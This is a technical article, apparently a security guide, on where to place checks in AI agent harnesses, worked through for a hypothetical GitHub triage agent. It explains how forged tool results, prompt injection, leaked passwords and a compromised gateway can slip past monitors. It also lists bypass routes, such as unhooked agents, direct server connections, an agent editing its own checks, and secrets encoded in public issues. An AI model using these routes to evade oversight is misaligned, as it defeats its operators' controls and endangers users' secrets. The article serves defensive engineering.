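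The harness may also restore results that no tool produced. *Trusted Message History*, from the agent toolkit Strands Agents, warns that the toolkit's agents treat message history as trusted input. If an application accepts history from a caller or loads it from shared storage, that history can contain forged tool results that steer the model's next step. The Python version carries a further risk because the agent runs any tool call in the last message without consulting the model.

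Strands provides a function that strips such calls from the end of the history, but it leaves forged results elsewhere in place. Strands therefore recommends accepting only history that the application produced itself or kept in storage that nobody else can write to. Masking secrets would not help, since a forged result need not contain any. Checking ordinary traffic in Strands also takes several registrations. A sample hook from AWS has separate callbacks for user messages, tool arguments and tool results.

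Summaries combine content from all these sources. When a conversation grows too long, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. A password that entered the context earlier may remain in the summary, and a stranger's claim may reappear as part of the harness's record of the conversation. Claude Code runs a hook before compaction that can prevent it, and another afterwards that cannot change the summary.

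### Images and output that arrives in pieces

Text filters don't read images. LiteLLM, a gateway for model and tool traffic, can check MCP tool results, and it specifies that it scans every text block and every string in the structured part of a result. That doesn't include a screenshot of a terminal, even if a password is legible in it. In Claude Code, a shell result includes a field that marks the output as an image, so a tool that normally returns text can also return an image.

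A check that examines each piece of streamed output separately misses a key split across two pieces, because neither piece matches the pattern. The harness can avoid this for tool results by waiting for the whole output before checking it, since the model reads nothing until the next request.

Streaming the model's reply to the user involves a trade-off between speed and checking the text before it appears. OpenAI's *Examples*, for its separate Guardrails library, labels one mode "fast" because it shows the output while the checks are still running, and another "slow" because it validates everything first. Masking text on the screen doesn't change the model's context. Claude Code has a hook that can hide API keys in a reply as it appears, but the transcript keeps the original text, and the model reads that text in later turns.

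### Other copies of a masked secret

An agent may be able to open other copies of a masked secret with its file or shell tools, as with the settings that OpenClaw's `config.get` returns. Besides the settings file and `.env`, the places OpenClaw lists for such copies include a file with login profiles and the model catalogues that the program generates for each agent.

To find these copies, the developer makes a second list that starts from the secrets. For each credential, it includes every place that holds a copy and every tool that can read that place. The triage agent's database password is in the settings file, which both `read_file` and the shell can open. It may also be in the environment of the test process, in test logs, and in a backup of the settings file from before an upgrade.

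OpenClaw considers a switch from stored credentials to references complete only when all supported credentials use references, the old plain-text values are gone from the files, and its audit command finds nothing. Operators must isolate credentials that cannot use references, such as login tokens that change automatically, from the agent or keep them in a separate proxy.

A clean audit doesn't rule out exposed secrets, because the audit recognises sensitive request headers by their names, as the February redactor did with configuration fields. OpenClaw also tells operators to treat backups and copied settings as live secrets until they delete them or move them out of the agent's reach.

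Hooks that select tools by name create the same kind of gap. A masking hook that applies only to Claude Code's file-reading tool does not run when the agent prints the file in the shell. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code provides a PowerShell tool instead of `Bash`, so a hook for `Bash` never runs.

### The triage agent's inventory

Suppose the maintainers run the triage agent on a harness with hooks like Claude Code's, and have registered one function that masks text in every successful tool result. Their inventory would look like this:

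| Path | Who can write to it | Checked today? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text from `read_issue` | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes | Mark as written by outsiders |
| Project files from `read_file` | Maintainers, and the agent through `write_file` | Yes | Deny access to the settings file |
| Output of successful shell commands | Maintainers, the agent, and any site a command downloads from | Yes | Apply the hook to all tools, whatever their names |
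| Output of failed commands, and other errors | The same people, plus the program that failed | No | Mask inside the tool, before it reports the error |
| Messages about refused, invalid or cancelled calls | The harness, sometimes repeating the model's arguments | No | Use fixed wording |
| Confirmations from `post_comment` and `write_file` | GitHub and the harness | Yes | Keep as it is |
| Notes from the memory store | The agent, after reading outsiders' text | Only when the agent reads them with the tool | Check notes when saving and when loading |
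| Sub-agent's report | The sub-agent, and anyone whose text it read | Only when it returns as a tool result | Make the main agent wait for the report |
| Restored conversation | Anyone who can write to the session storage | No | Restrict the storage, and check again on loading |
| Summary of earlier turns | A model, from everything in the context | No | Check the summary before using it |
| Standing instructions and instruction files | Maintainers, and the agent through `write_file` or the shell | No | Make these files read-only for the agent |
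| Tool descriptions | Authors of the tools | No | Keep a reviewed copy and compare it at start-up |
| Images attached to issues | Anyone with a GitHub account | No | Withhold them unless the task needs them |
| Partial output of a command still running | As for other shell output | Only piece by piece | Collect the whole output first |
| Tools hosted by the model provider | Any website or outside server | None in use | Require a review before anyone enables one |

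The seven tools produce fifteen rows, and the hook fully covers four of those rows. Failed commands are the highest priority, because the triage agent runs tests that fail, and their output is known to contain the password. The restored conversation matters little if only the harness can write to the session storage, but a great deal if a web form can supply that conversation.

The inventory also needs updating when the harness changes. Version 2.1.271 of Claude Code changed how sub-agents deliver reports in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in place of most permission prompts. The sub-agent now sends its report as an argument to a dedicated tool, and the field that used to contain the report holds only a short note. A hook that scans the old field for secrets still runs without an error but no longer receives the report.

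## Choosing where the check sits

The triage agent's masking hook fully covers only four of the fifteen paths because it runs at one point, after a tool succeeds. A check somewhere else would cover a different set. Developers have four main places to put it:

- the harness's tool dispatcher, which is the code that runs the tool the model asked for
- a gateway between the harness and the servers that provide tools
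- a proxy (a program that relays traffic) in front of the model's interface
- the boundary that the operating system and the network put around the agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares six positions for the check and finds a recurring trade-off. A check close to the file or service can reliably stop an action but has little information about its purpose, and moving the check closer to the model gives it more information about the task but less power to stop the action.

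### Checking before and after the call

Wherever the check sits, it has to run before each tool call to prevent effects such as a sent email, and again after the call to inspect what the tool returned.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate on each side of a tool call. Gate 1 evaluates the call by the label the conversation would have after it. Gate 2 inspects the actual return before it enters the context.

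One of their test tasks shows why Gate 1 has to look ahead. It includes a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. Suppose the agent has read nothing confidential so far, and the recipient is an outside law firm. A monitor that checks only the current label would fail like this:

1. The conversation contains nothing secret, so the monitor allows an email to the law firm.
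2. The tool reads the ledger and sends it.
3. The result arrives with the ledger's label, and the monitor learns that the data was confidential after the email has gone.

Gate 1 uses the tool's declaration that the call will bring in finance data. It combines the label for that data with the current label, which leaves only people allowed by both. The law firm isn't among them, so Gate 1 blocks the call before the tool opens the ledger.

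This works only if the declaration is accurate, which Kravchenko and colleagues list as an assumption. If the tool's author left out the finance data, Gate 1 would allow the call and Gate 2 would detect the problem too late. A developer can avoid depending on the declaration by splitting the tool into one that reads and one that sends. The ledger then passes through Gate 2 before the agent can request the email.

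Gate 2 is necessary for cases like the triage agent's failing tests, where only the output contains the password. It is also necessary because an outside server can return something other than what its tool declared.

A refusal also needs checking, because it gives the model information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected system file after receiving an injected instruction. The monitor refuses, but the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent emails that fact to the attacker. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records the refusal and treats the next call as suspect. Chinaei acknowledges that this can flag harmless calls and miss a leak that takes several steps.

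### In the harness's tool dispatcher

The dispatcher receives the tool's name, arguments, result and any error. It can also have access to the user's request and the history of earlier calls. It can refuse a call, change its arguments or replace its result. It handles the built-in shell and file tools as well as tools from outside servers, which matters for the triage agent because the database password comes through the shell and `read_file`.

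AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* is an example of a check inside the harness's own process. Its sample hook sends text to AWS's guardrail service and blocks the content if the service objects. The developer turns the hook on with one argument where the program creates the agent:

```
agent = Agent(
    model=model,
    tools=[web_search, get_customer_data],
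    hooks=[guardrail_hook],
)
```

AWS's sample has gaps that a developer can close. Before a call, it checks only arguments that are plain strings, so it misses text inside lists and nested objects. After a call, it reads only the text parts of the result. By contrast, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall for tool calls that collects strings from arguments nested up to 32 levels deep and treats a call as suspicious if it has to stop collecting early.

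Other weaknesses come from where the check sits. If a developer creates a second agent and forgets the `hooks` argument, that agent runs unchecked. *Governed MCP* (2026) similarly notes that one line of code can disable safety libraries that run inside the agent's process. AEGIS patches the model providers' libraries when the program starts, so developers don't have to remember to add the check to each agent, but Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that the agent makes outside those libraries.

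The dispatcher also misses content that enters the model's context without a tool call, including restored conversations, instruction files, summaries and tool descriptions. A developer can cover most of these by moving the return check from the dispatcher to the function that assembles the request. The check still can't cover tools that the model provider runs on its own servers.

Anyone who can edit the harness's code or settings can switch the check off. That includes the triage agent itself, if it can edit those files through `write_file` or the shell.

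### In a gateway on the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the messages between a harness and the programs that offer tools, called MCP servers. The harness first requests a server's list of tools, then passes each tool's name, description and expected arguments to the model. When the model requests a call, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which returns the result.

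Before Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, each agent framework had its own format for tools. *Governed MCP* argues that the common format makes MCP a natural chokepoint, because one gateway can handle every framework's calls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers now download MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month.

The harness connects to a gateway instead of directly to the servers, and the gateway relays traffic between them. Tool descriptions, calls and results all pass through the gateway, so it can hide a tool, refuse a call or rewrite a result.

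ARM works this way. It runs as a separate process and is the only MCP proxy between the agent and the tool servers. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends its request to ARM.
2. ARM applies fixed limits, such as refusing arguments that contain credentials or refer to protected files.
3. ARM traces where the call's inputs came from and refuses the call if an input is not trustworthy enough.
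4. ARM applies restrictions derived from the tool's argument list, and then the operator's own rules.
5. If every layer passes the call, ARM forwards it, records the source of the result, and returns the result to the agent.

Because ARM runs outside the agent's process, the agent cannot rewrite ARM's rules in memory. Chinaei claims complete mediation for this design, but that requires the operator to route every tool call through the proxy, which Chinaei calls "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". If the harness ran the shell directly, the triage agent's first shell command would bypass ARM. ARM would cover the shell only if the maintainers offered it through an MCP server and removed the built-in version.

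*Mandato* (2026), a similar proxy, depends less on the operator configuring the agent correctly. Its tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so an agent that contacts a server directly cannot open a session.

Gateways can also apply rules about who wrote the data. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on GitHub's automation service, has a gateway that removes issues and comments from insufficiently trusted authors before the model reads them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a GitHub-specific component that labels each item and a small reference monitor that compares those labels with the agent's. Developers can add another data source by writing a new labelling component, without changing the monitor.

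The gateway's trust setting can keep the triage agent from reading the reports it is meant to answer. According to GitHub, the gateway by default admits only content from a public project's owners, members and collaborators, with a few exceptions such as merged changes and trusted bots. For community triage, GitHub suggests a lower level that admits past contributors but still excludes people with no history on the project, who file many of the bug reports. To let the agent read those reports, the maintainers would have to admit everyone, and GitHub advises against applying the output of a workflow that does so without review.

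GitHub's design also shows how data can bypass a gateway. Setup steps that run before the agent starts can fetch the same issues with GitHub's command-line program, which doesn't use MCP. GitHub therefore runs a second proxy for those commands. This proxy applies the minimum trust level but not the lists of blocked users, and a workflow's author can turn it off with one setting.

In the triage agent's inventory, a gateway would cover `read_issue` and `post_comment` if they came from an MCP server. It would miss the built-in file tools, the shell, restored conversations, instruction files and summaries. It would also miss some traffic under the July 2026 version of MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an extension that lets servers supply interactive pages for the harness to display. Those pages send messages directly to the harness, so a gateway receives only what the harness forwards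 to a server.

Whoever controls the harness's list of servers can bypass the gateway by adding a direct connection, unless the servers refuse one.

### In front of the model's interface

A proxy in front of the model's interface receives the complete request, including instructions, tool descriptions, images, old tool results and summaries, so it covers more of the inventory than any other position. Sub-agents' requests also go through it if they use the same address. It can edit or block a request, and remove a tool call from the model's reply before the harness acts on it.

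The exceptions are history stored on the provider's servers and tools that the provider runs. A Strands agent can also run a tool call left over in a restored conversation without contacting this proxy.

The proxy has little information about where text came from. A request shows which tool produced each ordinary result, but a summary may mix a maintainer's words with a stranger's without marking which are which. The proxy can search the summary for a known password, but it can't determine whether a sentence came from an outsider unless the harness sends labels along.

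The proxy also has to make the same replacement every time, because the harness resends the original text on each turn. A random marker or a timestamp in the replacement would cause misses in the provider's cache.

AWS's model-level guardrails sit at the model call. An administrator can make them mandatory for every model call in an AWS account, so the developer of one agent can't switch them off. Developers can also tag the parts of a prompt that need checking, so that trusted text such as standing instructions can skip the check. If a harness tagged only the user's message, tool results would go unchecked even though the mandatory guardrail ran on every call.

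*ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for agents, combines this position with the dispatcher. A hook in the harness checks each tool call, and a proxy in front of the model scans prompts and replies. The proxy catches tool requests in the model's reply that get past the hook.

Whoever holds the provider's key can usually bypass the proxy by calling the provider directly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that Agentic Workflows keeps the key in the proxy and does not give it to the agent. This is an exception to the trade-off that Surapani and colleagues describe, because the proxy is next to the model and still hard to avoid. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container (an isolated environment for running programs). Any program there may be able to use the model through the proxy.

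### At the operating-system and network boundary

The operating system controls which files a process can open, and a firewall controls which addresses it can reach. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that these controls cover paths that checks on tool calls may miss. When the triage agent runs a test script, the dispatcher receives only the command, while the operating system handles every file the script opens.

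GitHub's design uses both controls. The agent runs in a container whose only route to the network is a firewall that allows only listed domains. The container exposes the machine's files as read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. The setup program gives up its power to change the firewall rules before it starts the agent, so the agent can't remove them just by following an injected instruction.

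These controls usually allow or refuse access without editing the data. If the test process can read the database password, the operating system will not delete it from an error message. The firewall has to permit GitHub's own address for a triage agent to work, and GitHub points out that an agent could encode secrets in a public issue. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox can stop a command that deletes every file but can't judge whether an email fits the user's task.

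A check here can't inspect the text that the harness puts into the context, but it can prevent the agent from reading a secret, which removes several rows from the inventory. Only people with administrative control of the machine, or of the configuration that launches the container, should be able to turn the check off.

### Delay, outages and compromise

#### Delay

Simple rules add little delay. Chinaei ran ARM's full set of checks 100 times on a laptop-class processor and measured a median of less than 1 millisecond. Yuan and colleagues timed AEGIS over 1,000 consecutive calls, including the trip to a separate checking service on the same machine. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took 23.1 milliseconds or less. At the median, fifty tool calls would add about 0.4 seconds to a run, which is less than 1% of the total because model calls commonly take 1 to 30 seconds each.

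Those measurements cover rules applied to tool calls on a local machine. They leave out long tool results and the network delay of reaching a remote service. A check that uses another model would be much slower. If it took one second and ran before and after each of fifty calls, it would add 100 seconds. Human approval is slower still, and AEGIS pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a reviewer.

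A proxy in front of the model also receives old text again with each request. If each of fifty steps adds 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), a dispatcher would scan 100,000 tokens in total, while a proxy that scanned every request in full would scan 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. The proxy can avoid most of this scanning by recording which passages it has already checked under the current rules.

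#### Outages

If every call depends on one component, a failure there stops the agent. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Adding a model proxy with the same reliability brings the total to about 86 minutes, if the two fail independently.

The operator has to decide whether to allow or refuse calls during those minutes. *Mandato* refuses calls when its enforcement component fails. Letting them through would keep the agent running, but an attacker could then bypass the check by crashing it. AWS's sample has no code to handle a guardrail service that doesn't respond, so a developer who copies it should cut the connection in a test and see what the agent does. For the triage agent, refusing is the better choice, since a bug report can wait an hour.

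#### Compromise

A gateway holds credentials for many tools and handles their data, so anyone who takes it over gains more than they would from a single tool. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway for model and tool traffic. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for about 40 minutes on 24 March before PyPI quarantined them. The OSV vulnerability database also lists both versions as affected.

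Both versions had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway. The code searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM also warned people who had not chosen to install the gateway, because other agent software could have installed it as a dependency.

LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process, and suspects the attackers used a maintainer's account. It later reported that its team and an outside firm, Veria Labs, had found no signs of compromise in the last 20 versions.

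The malicious code searched machines for stored secrets, and LiteLLM does not report that the code intercepted tool results. The incident is therefore strong evidence that attackers target gateway software, but it doesn't show how often gateway traffic leaks. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, which any operator can do.

Operators can also store secrets in separate places. In GitHub's design, the gateway holds the tool credentials and the model proxy holds the model provider's key, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically get the other's secrets. This separation is limited because the gateway also uses the Docker socket, the interface for starting containers on the machine, and an attacker who controls that socket generally controls the machine.

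Audit logs can end up storing secrets too. ARM logs the arguments of every call, including calls it refuses. If it refuses a call because an argument contains a password, the password goes into the log unless the operator masks it there too.

### A combination for the triage agent

The table compares the four positions for the triage agent. "Misses" refers to paths in its inventory.

| Position | What it receives | What it can change | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
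|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatcher in the harness | Calls, results and errors, with the task and history | Refuse or edit calls, and replace results | Restored conversations, instruction files, summaries and tool descriptions, unless the check moves to where the harness assembles requests | Anyone who can edit the harness, possibly including the agent |
| MCP gateway | Descriptions, calls and results of MCP tools | Hide tools, refuse calls and rewrite results | Built-in shell and file tools, and everything the harness inserts itself | Whoever controls the list of servers, unless servers accept only the gateway |
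| Proxy in front of the model | Complete requests and replies | Edit or block requests, and remove tool calls from replies | The origin of mixed text, server-side history, and effects inside a tool | Whoever holds the provider's key or can change the model's address |
| Operating system and network | File access, processes and network destinations | Allow or refuse access | The content of permitted files and messages, and all text in the context | The machine's administrator |

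No single row is enough, and Surapani and colleagues also recommend layers. The maintainers don't need the same check four times, though. Each position should do the part that the others do badly:

1. **Operating system and network.** Run the agent in a container without the settings file. Run the tests in a separate container that has the database password, and return only their output. Allow network connections only to the gateway, the model proxy and the few sites that the tests need. This also makes the remaining components harder to avoid.
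2. **Harness.** Put the main check here, with one gate before every call and another where the harness assembles the model's request. The second gate masks the password in test output, whether the tests pass or fail. Keep the checking code and its settings outside any folder that the agent can write to.
3. **MCP gateway.** Give it the only GitHub token, and limit that token to reading issues and posting comments. As in GitHub's system, hold each comment until the agent finishes, scan it for secrets, and cap the number of comments per run.
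4. **Model proxy.** Give it the only copy of the model provider's key, and search each request for the exact database password. The harness should already have removed it, so a match means that some path is missing from the inventory. The proxy should stop the run and alert a maintainer.

The maintainers should start with the containers, because an agent that can't open the settings file can't leak it through a path that nobody listed. The harness check comes next, since the test output still has to reach the model. A small project could postpone the gateway if `post_comment` is the only tool that writes to GitHub, the harness check covers it, and the token stays in the harness's process, where the shell can't reach it.

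GitHub's Agentic Workflows already provides much of this arrangement, including the firewall, gateway, model proxy and delayed comments. But according to GitHub Next, it tracks confidentiality labels without yet enforcing them, so it can't apply the most important rule here, which is to keep a private project's data out of a public one. The maintainers would still need their own check on what the tests return.

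## Making the path impossible to skip, and testing that it is

The triage agent's maintainers now have one check before every tool call and another where the harness assembles the model's request, but so far only convention ensures that data passes through them. A developer could later add a tool that appends its result straight to the request, and an attacker could write a forged result into a stored conversation.

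Three techniques enforce the convention, each against a different threat. A type whose values only the check can create stops a forgetful developer. A signature on each message stops someone who can write to the conversation's storage. A separate process that holds the credentials stops hostile code inside the harness.

### A type that only the check can create

The code that sends requests to the model, called the model client, can accept only values of one special type. If the constructor of that type is private to the module containing the check, ordinary code elsewhere has no way to make such a value:

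```
module chokepoint
    type Checked                          # private constructor
    function check(call, raw) -> Checked
        return Checked(redact(call, raw))

module model_client
    function append(message: Checked)

append(check(call, read_file(path)))      # compiles
append(read_file(path))                   # error: expected Checked, got text
```

Before the program runs, the compiler reports the mistake in the last line. It reports the same mistake if an error handler tries to append an exception's message.

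The `check` function returns the text itself instead of a yes or no. If it returned only a verdict, a developer could check one copy of a file, then read the file again and append the unchecked copy.

A type doesn't stop a developer who works around it on purpose. Many languages allow a cast, which declares that a value has a type without constructing it properly, and some allow reflection, which lets a program reach private constructors. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a server on which an agent writes Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT bans unchecked casts and reflection, and all access to files, processes and the network goes through one library. The compiler checks the agent's code as well as the developer's. TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`, which the agent's program can transform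 only with functions that have no side effects. For example, the program can convert a password to capital letters, but it won't compile if it tries to write the password to a file.

Odersky and colleagues could not ban exceptions, because ordinary events such as running out of memory raise them. Instead, TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into values, which the harness can also wrap as `Classified`. The Scala compiler, the library and the runtime become trusted code.

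Python ignores type annotations when a program runs, so a Python harness has to check the type itself. Browsers already do this with a feature called Trusted Types. When a website turns it on, the browser throws an error if a script passes an ordinary string to a risky function, such as one that inserts HTML into the page. The function accepts only objects created by the site's own named policies. A Python harness can copy this by testing the class of every value that reaches `append`. If a path skips the policy check, the error then stops the program during the run rather than at build time. Trusted Types also has a mode that only reports violations. A similar mode would help maintainers of an existing harness count its unchecked paths before they start blocking them.

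### A signed receipt on each tool message

The `Checked` type is lost when the harness saves a conversation to disk. To load it again, a developer has to turn the stored text back into `Checked` values, and the easy way is to assume that nobody has tampered with the text. An attacker who can write to the storage can then add a tool result that no tool produced, which is the attack Strands Agents warns about.

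A receipt lets the model client detect this. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that signs a short record of every tool call, including the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.) The model never has the signing key, so it can't invent a receipt for a call that didn't happen. That design hashes the raw output. A chokepoint should hash the redacted text instead, because that is what the client will send:

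```
# in the chokepoint
text    = shorten(redact(call, raw))
record  = [conversation_id, call_id, tool_name, hash(text), rules_version]
receipt = sign(private_key, record)

# in the model client, before each request
for m in tool_messages
    require verify(public_key, m.record, m.receipt)
    require m.record.hash == hash(m.text)
    require m.record.conversation_id == this_conversation
    require m.record.call_id == m.call_id, used only once
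    require m.record.rules_version == current_version
```

The hash exposes edited text. The two identifiers stop an attacker from reusing a genuine result from another conversation or repeating one within the same conversation. A result with an old rules version goes back through the check, so a fix to a masking rule also reaches stored conversations. Any shortening has to happen before signing, or the hash won't match.

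Identifiers are necessary because a signature doesn't show when someone made it. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool for verifying saved machine-learning models, therefore accepts a file and signature that were once valid if somebody presents them again later. The pseudocode still has a similar gap. An attacker who restores last week's copy of the whole conversation will pass every test, because each receipt in it is genuine. To close the gap, the harness would have to keep the latest message number somewhere the attacker can't write.

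HMAC, a common signature method, uses one shared key for signing and verifying, so a model client that can verify receipts can also forge them. With a public-key method such as Ed25519, the client needs only the public key, which can't sign receipts. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested both methods in a system where one agent sends signed lists of requirements to others. The two methods gave identical verdicts on 832 stored lists. They rejected all 171 lists tampered with after signing, but accepted all 129 that injected text had corrupted before signing.

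At a chokepoint, a receipt therefore shows only that the check ran. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) issues receipts from a proxy outside the agent's process and is designed to keep them from being taken as proof of anything more. Its API has separate keys for different kinds of source and no function for signing untrusted tool text or the model's own prose as evidence.

Every kind of stored content needs the same treatment. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a component that drops unsigned memory records before the model reads them. The component checked only memory, so an attacker could still deliver the same text as a fake tool result. Summaries also need receipts, so the harness has to send each one through the chokepoint as new text.

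### A separate process that holds the credentials

Neither technique protects against hostile code inside the harness, such as a compromised library. Code in the same process can often call a private constructor, copy the signing key from memory, or replace the function that verifies receipts. *Agenra* has the same limit because the boundary between its agent and its monitor depends on object identity within one Python process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code.

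The remedy is to move the check, the signing key and the tools' credentials into another process, under a different user account or in another container, so that the harness can't read that process's memory or files. The harness sends each tool call to this process, which runs the tool, then redacts, signs and returns the result. Hostile code in the harness can still try to contact GitHub directly, but without a token it can't read private data or post a comment.

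Local files and public web pages need no credentials, so the container and firewall still have to block direct access to them. The model proxy, which already holds the model provider's key, can verify the receipts before it forwards a request. Because that key and the signing key are both outside the harness, hostile code in the harness can no longer get an unchecked tool message past the proxy. That code can still hide text in the user's message or make any call that the rules permit.

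### What happens to a tool nobody labelled

These techniques make the check run on a new tool's results, but many rules also depend on labels such as "public" or "written by outsiders" that someone has to supply. If the tool's author forgets to supply them, the outcome depends on the default.

In May 2026 Microsoft added labels as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. The post calls a trusted public string "the safe default", but it also lists the treatment of unlabelled tools among the current limitations and asks developers whether such tools should count as untrusted instead.

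The permissive default is convenient for existing agents, which keep working while their developers add labels one tool at a time. It is also the wrong way round by the standard of fail-safe defaults, because a forgotten label produces no error. Suppose a colleague gives the triage agent a `read_test_log` tool with no label, and `post_comment` accepts only public data. The table shows how that one rule would behave when the agent has read a log and then wants to comment:

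| Default for an unlabelled result | Log contains the password | Log is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | Allows the comment | Allows the comment |
| Untrusted, but still public | Allows the comment | Allows the comment |
| Untrusted and private | Blocks it | Blocks it until someone adds a label |
| Unknown | Blocks it, if the classifying function finds the password or there is no such function | Allows it, if the function classifies the log as public |

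The second row shows that treating data as untrusted by default only partly solves the problem. It protects tools that reject text from outsiders, such as `write_file` in Microsoft's example, but a secret from an unlabelled tool would still count as public.

The last row is the approach Kravchenko and colleagues take in APPA, which treats "unknown" as a missing label rather than a middle level between trusted and suspicious. APPA keeps the label established so far alongside a list of unclassified sources, and the agent continues working. When a sensitive sink needs the missing label, APPA runs a cast, a function that inspects the unclassified result and assigns a label. Each cast has a limit, declared in advance, on how permissive a label it may assign. If no cast applies or the cast fails, APPA blocks the call. An agent that only reads and sorts issues never needs to run a cast.

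Kravchenko and colleagues proved that any call that passes this way would also have passed with complete labels, as long as no cast assigns a label that is too permissive. A cast that recognises passwords only by their format wouldn't meet that condition. The casts are therefore trusted code, and the safety of "unknown" depends on them.

Machine-checked proofs don't settle the question of defaults either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a harness with proofs that it carries labels correctly, but the harness treats unlabelled values as trusted and public. The proofs concern the labels the harness receives, so a missing label would lead it to the wrong answer without contradicting any theorem.

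The maintainers don't need a default label for their own tools if they make the label a required part of every tool's definition, so that a tool without one fails to build. They still need a default for tools from outside servers, whose tool lists can change while the agent runs. For the triage agent, "untrusted and private" is the sensible default until they have a tested cast. An undeclared tool might also send data out, so they should treat it as a sink too.

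### How researchers looked for missing checks in Linux

Linux developers had a similar problem in 2001, when they were adding security hooks throughout the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each hook was a call to a replaceable policy module. Developers had placed the hooks by hand, next to the operations they guarded instead of at a single entrance. Three researchers at IBM used two methods to look for operations that lacked a hook.

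In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) used types to find code paths that skip a security hook. Their scripts marked sensitive kernel objects as "unchecked" where the code declared them, and marked the functions that operate on them as requiring "checked" objects. Only a security hook could change an object from unchecked to checked. The analysis tool CQUAL then reported every route from an unchecked object to a function that needed a checked one.

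It reported 524 type errors in four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialise an object or count references to it. After the researchers identified those functions by hand, 126 errors remained.

They showed that at least one error was exploitable. To lock a file, the kernel looked it up by number, checked permission, and then looked it up by number again. An attacker's program could point the number at a different file between the two lookups. The developers fixed the bug in later kernels. An agent's harness has the same bug if it checks one copy of a result and sends another, which is why `check` returns the text.

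The same team also logged every hook and sensitive operation in a running kernel, as described in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002). They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so an operation that usually followed a hook but sometimes didn't was suspicious.

This exposed `setgroups16`, an old system call that sets which groups a process belongs to. Most of the old 16-bit calls convert their numbers and pass them to the modern version, which has a hook, but `setgroups16` processed its list of groups itself and never reached the hook. The standard C library didn't offer the call, so the researchers had to write their exploit in assembly language. In a harness, the likely equivalent is a function for an older tool format that developers no longer use but that still works.

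Both methods can miss errors. A common benchmark, one of the programs the team ran to exercise the kernel, reached only about 20% of the kernel's code. CQUAL could examine paths that no test had run, but it missed some cases where the code copied an unchecked field into a checked variable. A harness is far smaller than a kernel, so its maintainers can use both a type check and a run-time log.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

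Proofs can go further than either method, but only for the code and traffic they cover. For every call that *Agenra*'s monitor admits, proofs in Lean establish three things:

- where the policy says which tool must have produced an argument, that tool did produce it;
- both the user's permissions and the application's own limits allow each declared effect of the call;
- the monitor deducted the call from its quota before the tool ran, so a failed attempt still counts.

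Python code outside Lean translates the policy, passes calls to the monitor and runs the tools. The guarantee holds only if this code runs exactly the call that Lean approved, the tools do only what their declarations list, and calls run one at a time.

A chokepoint depends most on the assumption that every relevant send, write, delegation and protected response passes through a sink that the policy models. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately broke the rule about declarations by registering a batch tool with fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. In the triage agent, `post_comment` would be a modelled sink, but Agenra's guarantee would cover the agent's outgoing data only if either the policy also modelled the shell or the firewall blocked the shell's network connections.

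Agenra's experiments don't show that it stops more attacks than a handwritten guard. In 20 attacked runs with the model Qwen, an unguarded agent made 15 unauthorised sends, and it made none with either Agenra or the researchers' handwritten guard. When the researchers later replayed recorded calls, Agenra's original policy admitted five that the handwritten guard rejected, because the policy had no rule about which tool must produce the message. They then added that rule. The proofs are still a reason to expect correct enforcement in cases that nobody tested.

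Garby and colleagues leave less code outside the proof because the program they verified is the harness that calls the model. They show the danger of leaving code unprotected with CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels through it. The interpreter ran inside an ordinary Python loop that retried after failures. Whether the interpreter blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could reveal one bit. Because the tracking did not cover the loop, an attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

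Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to study agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. Dongol proved that if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads such text, injections reveal nothing that the plan couldn't have revealed anyway. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker doesn't see the timing of messages.

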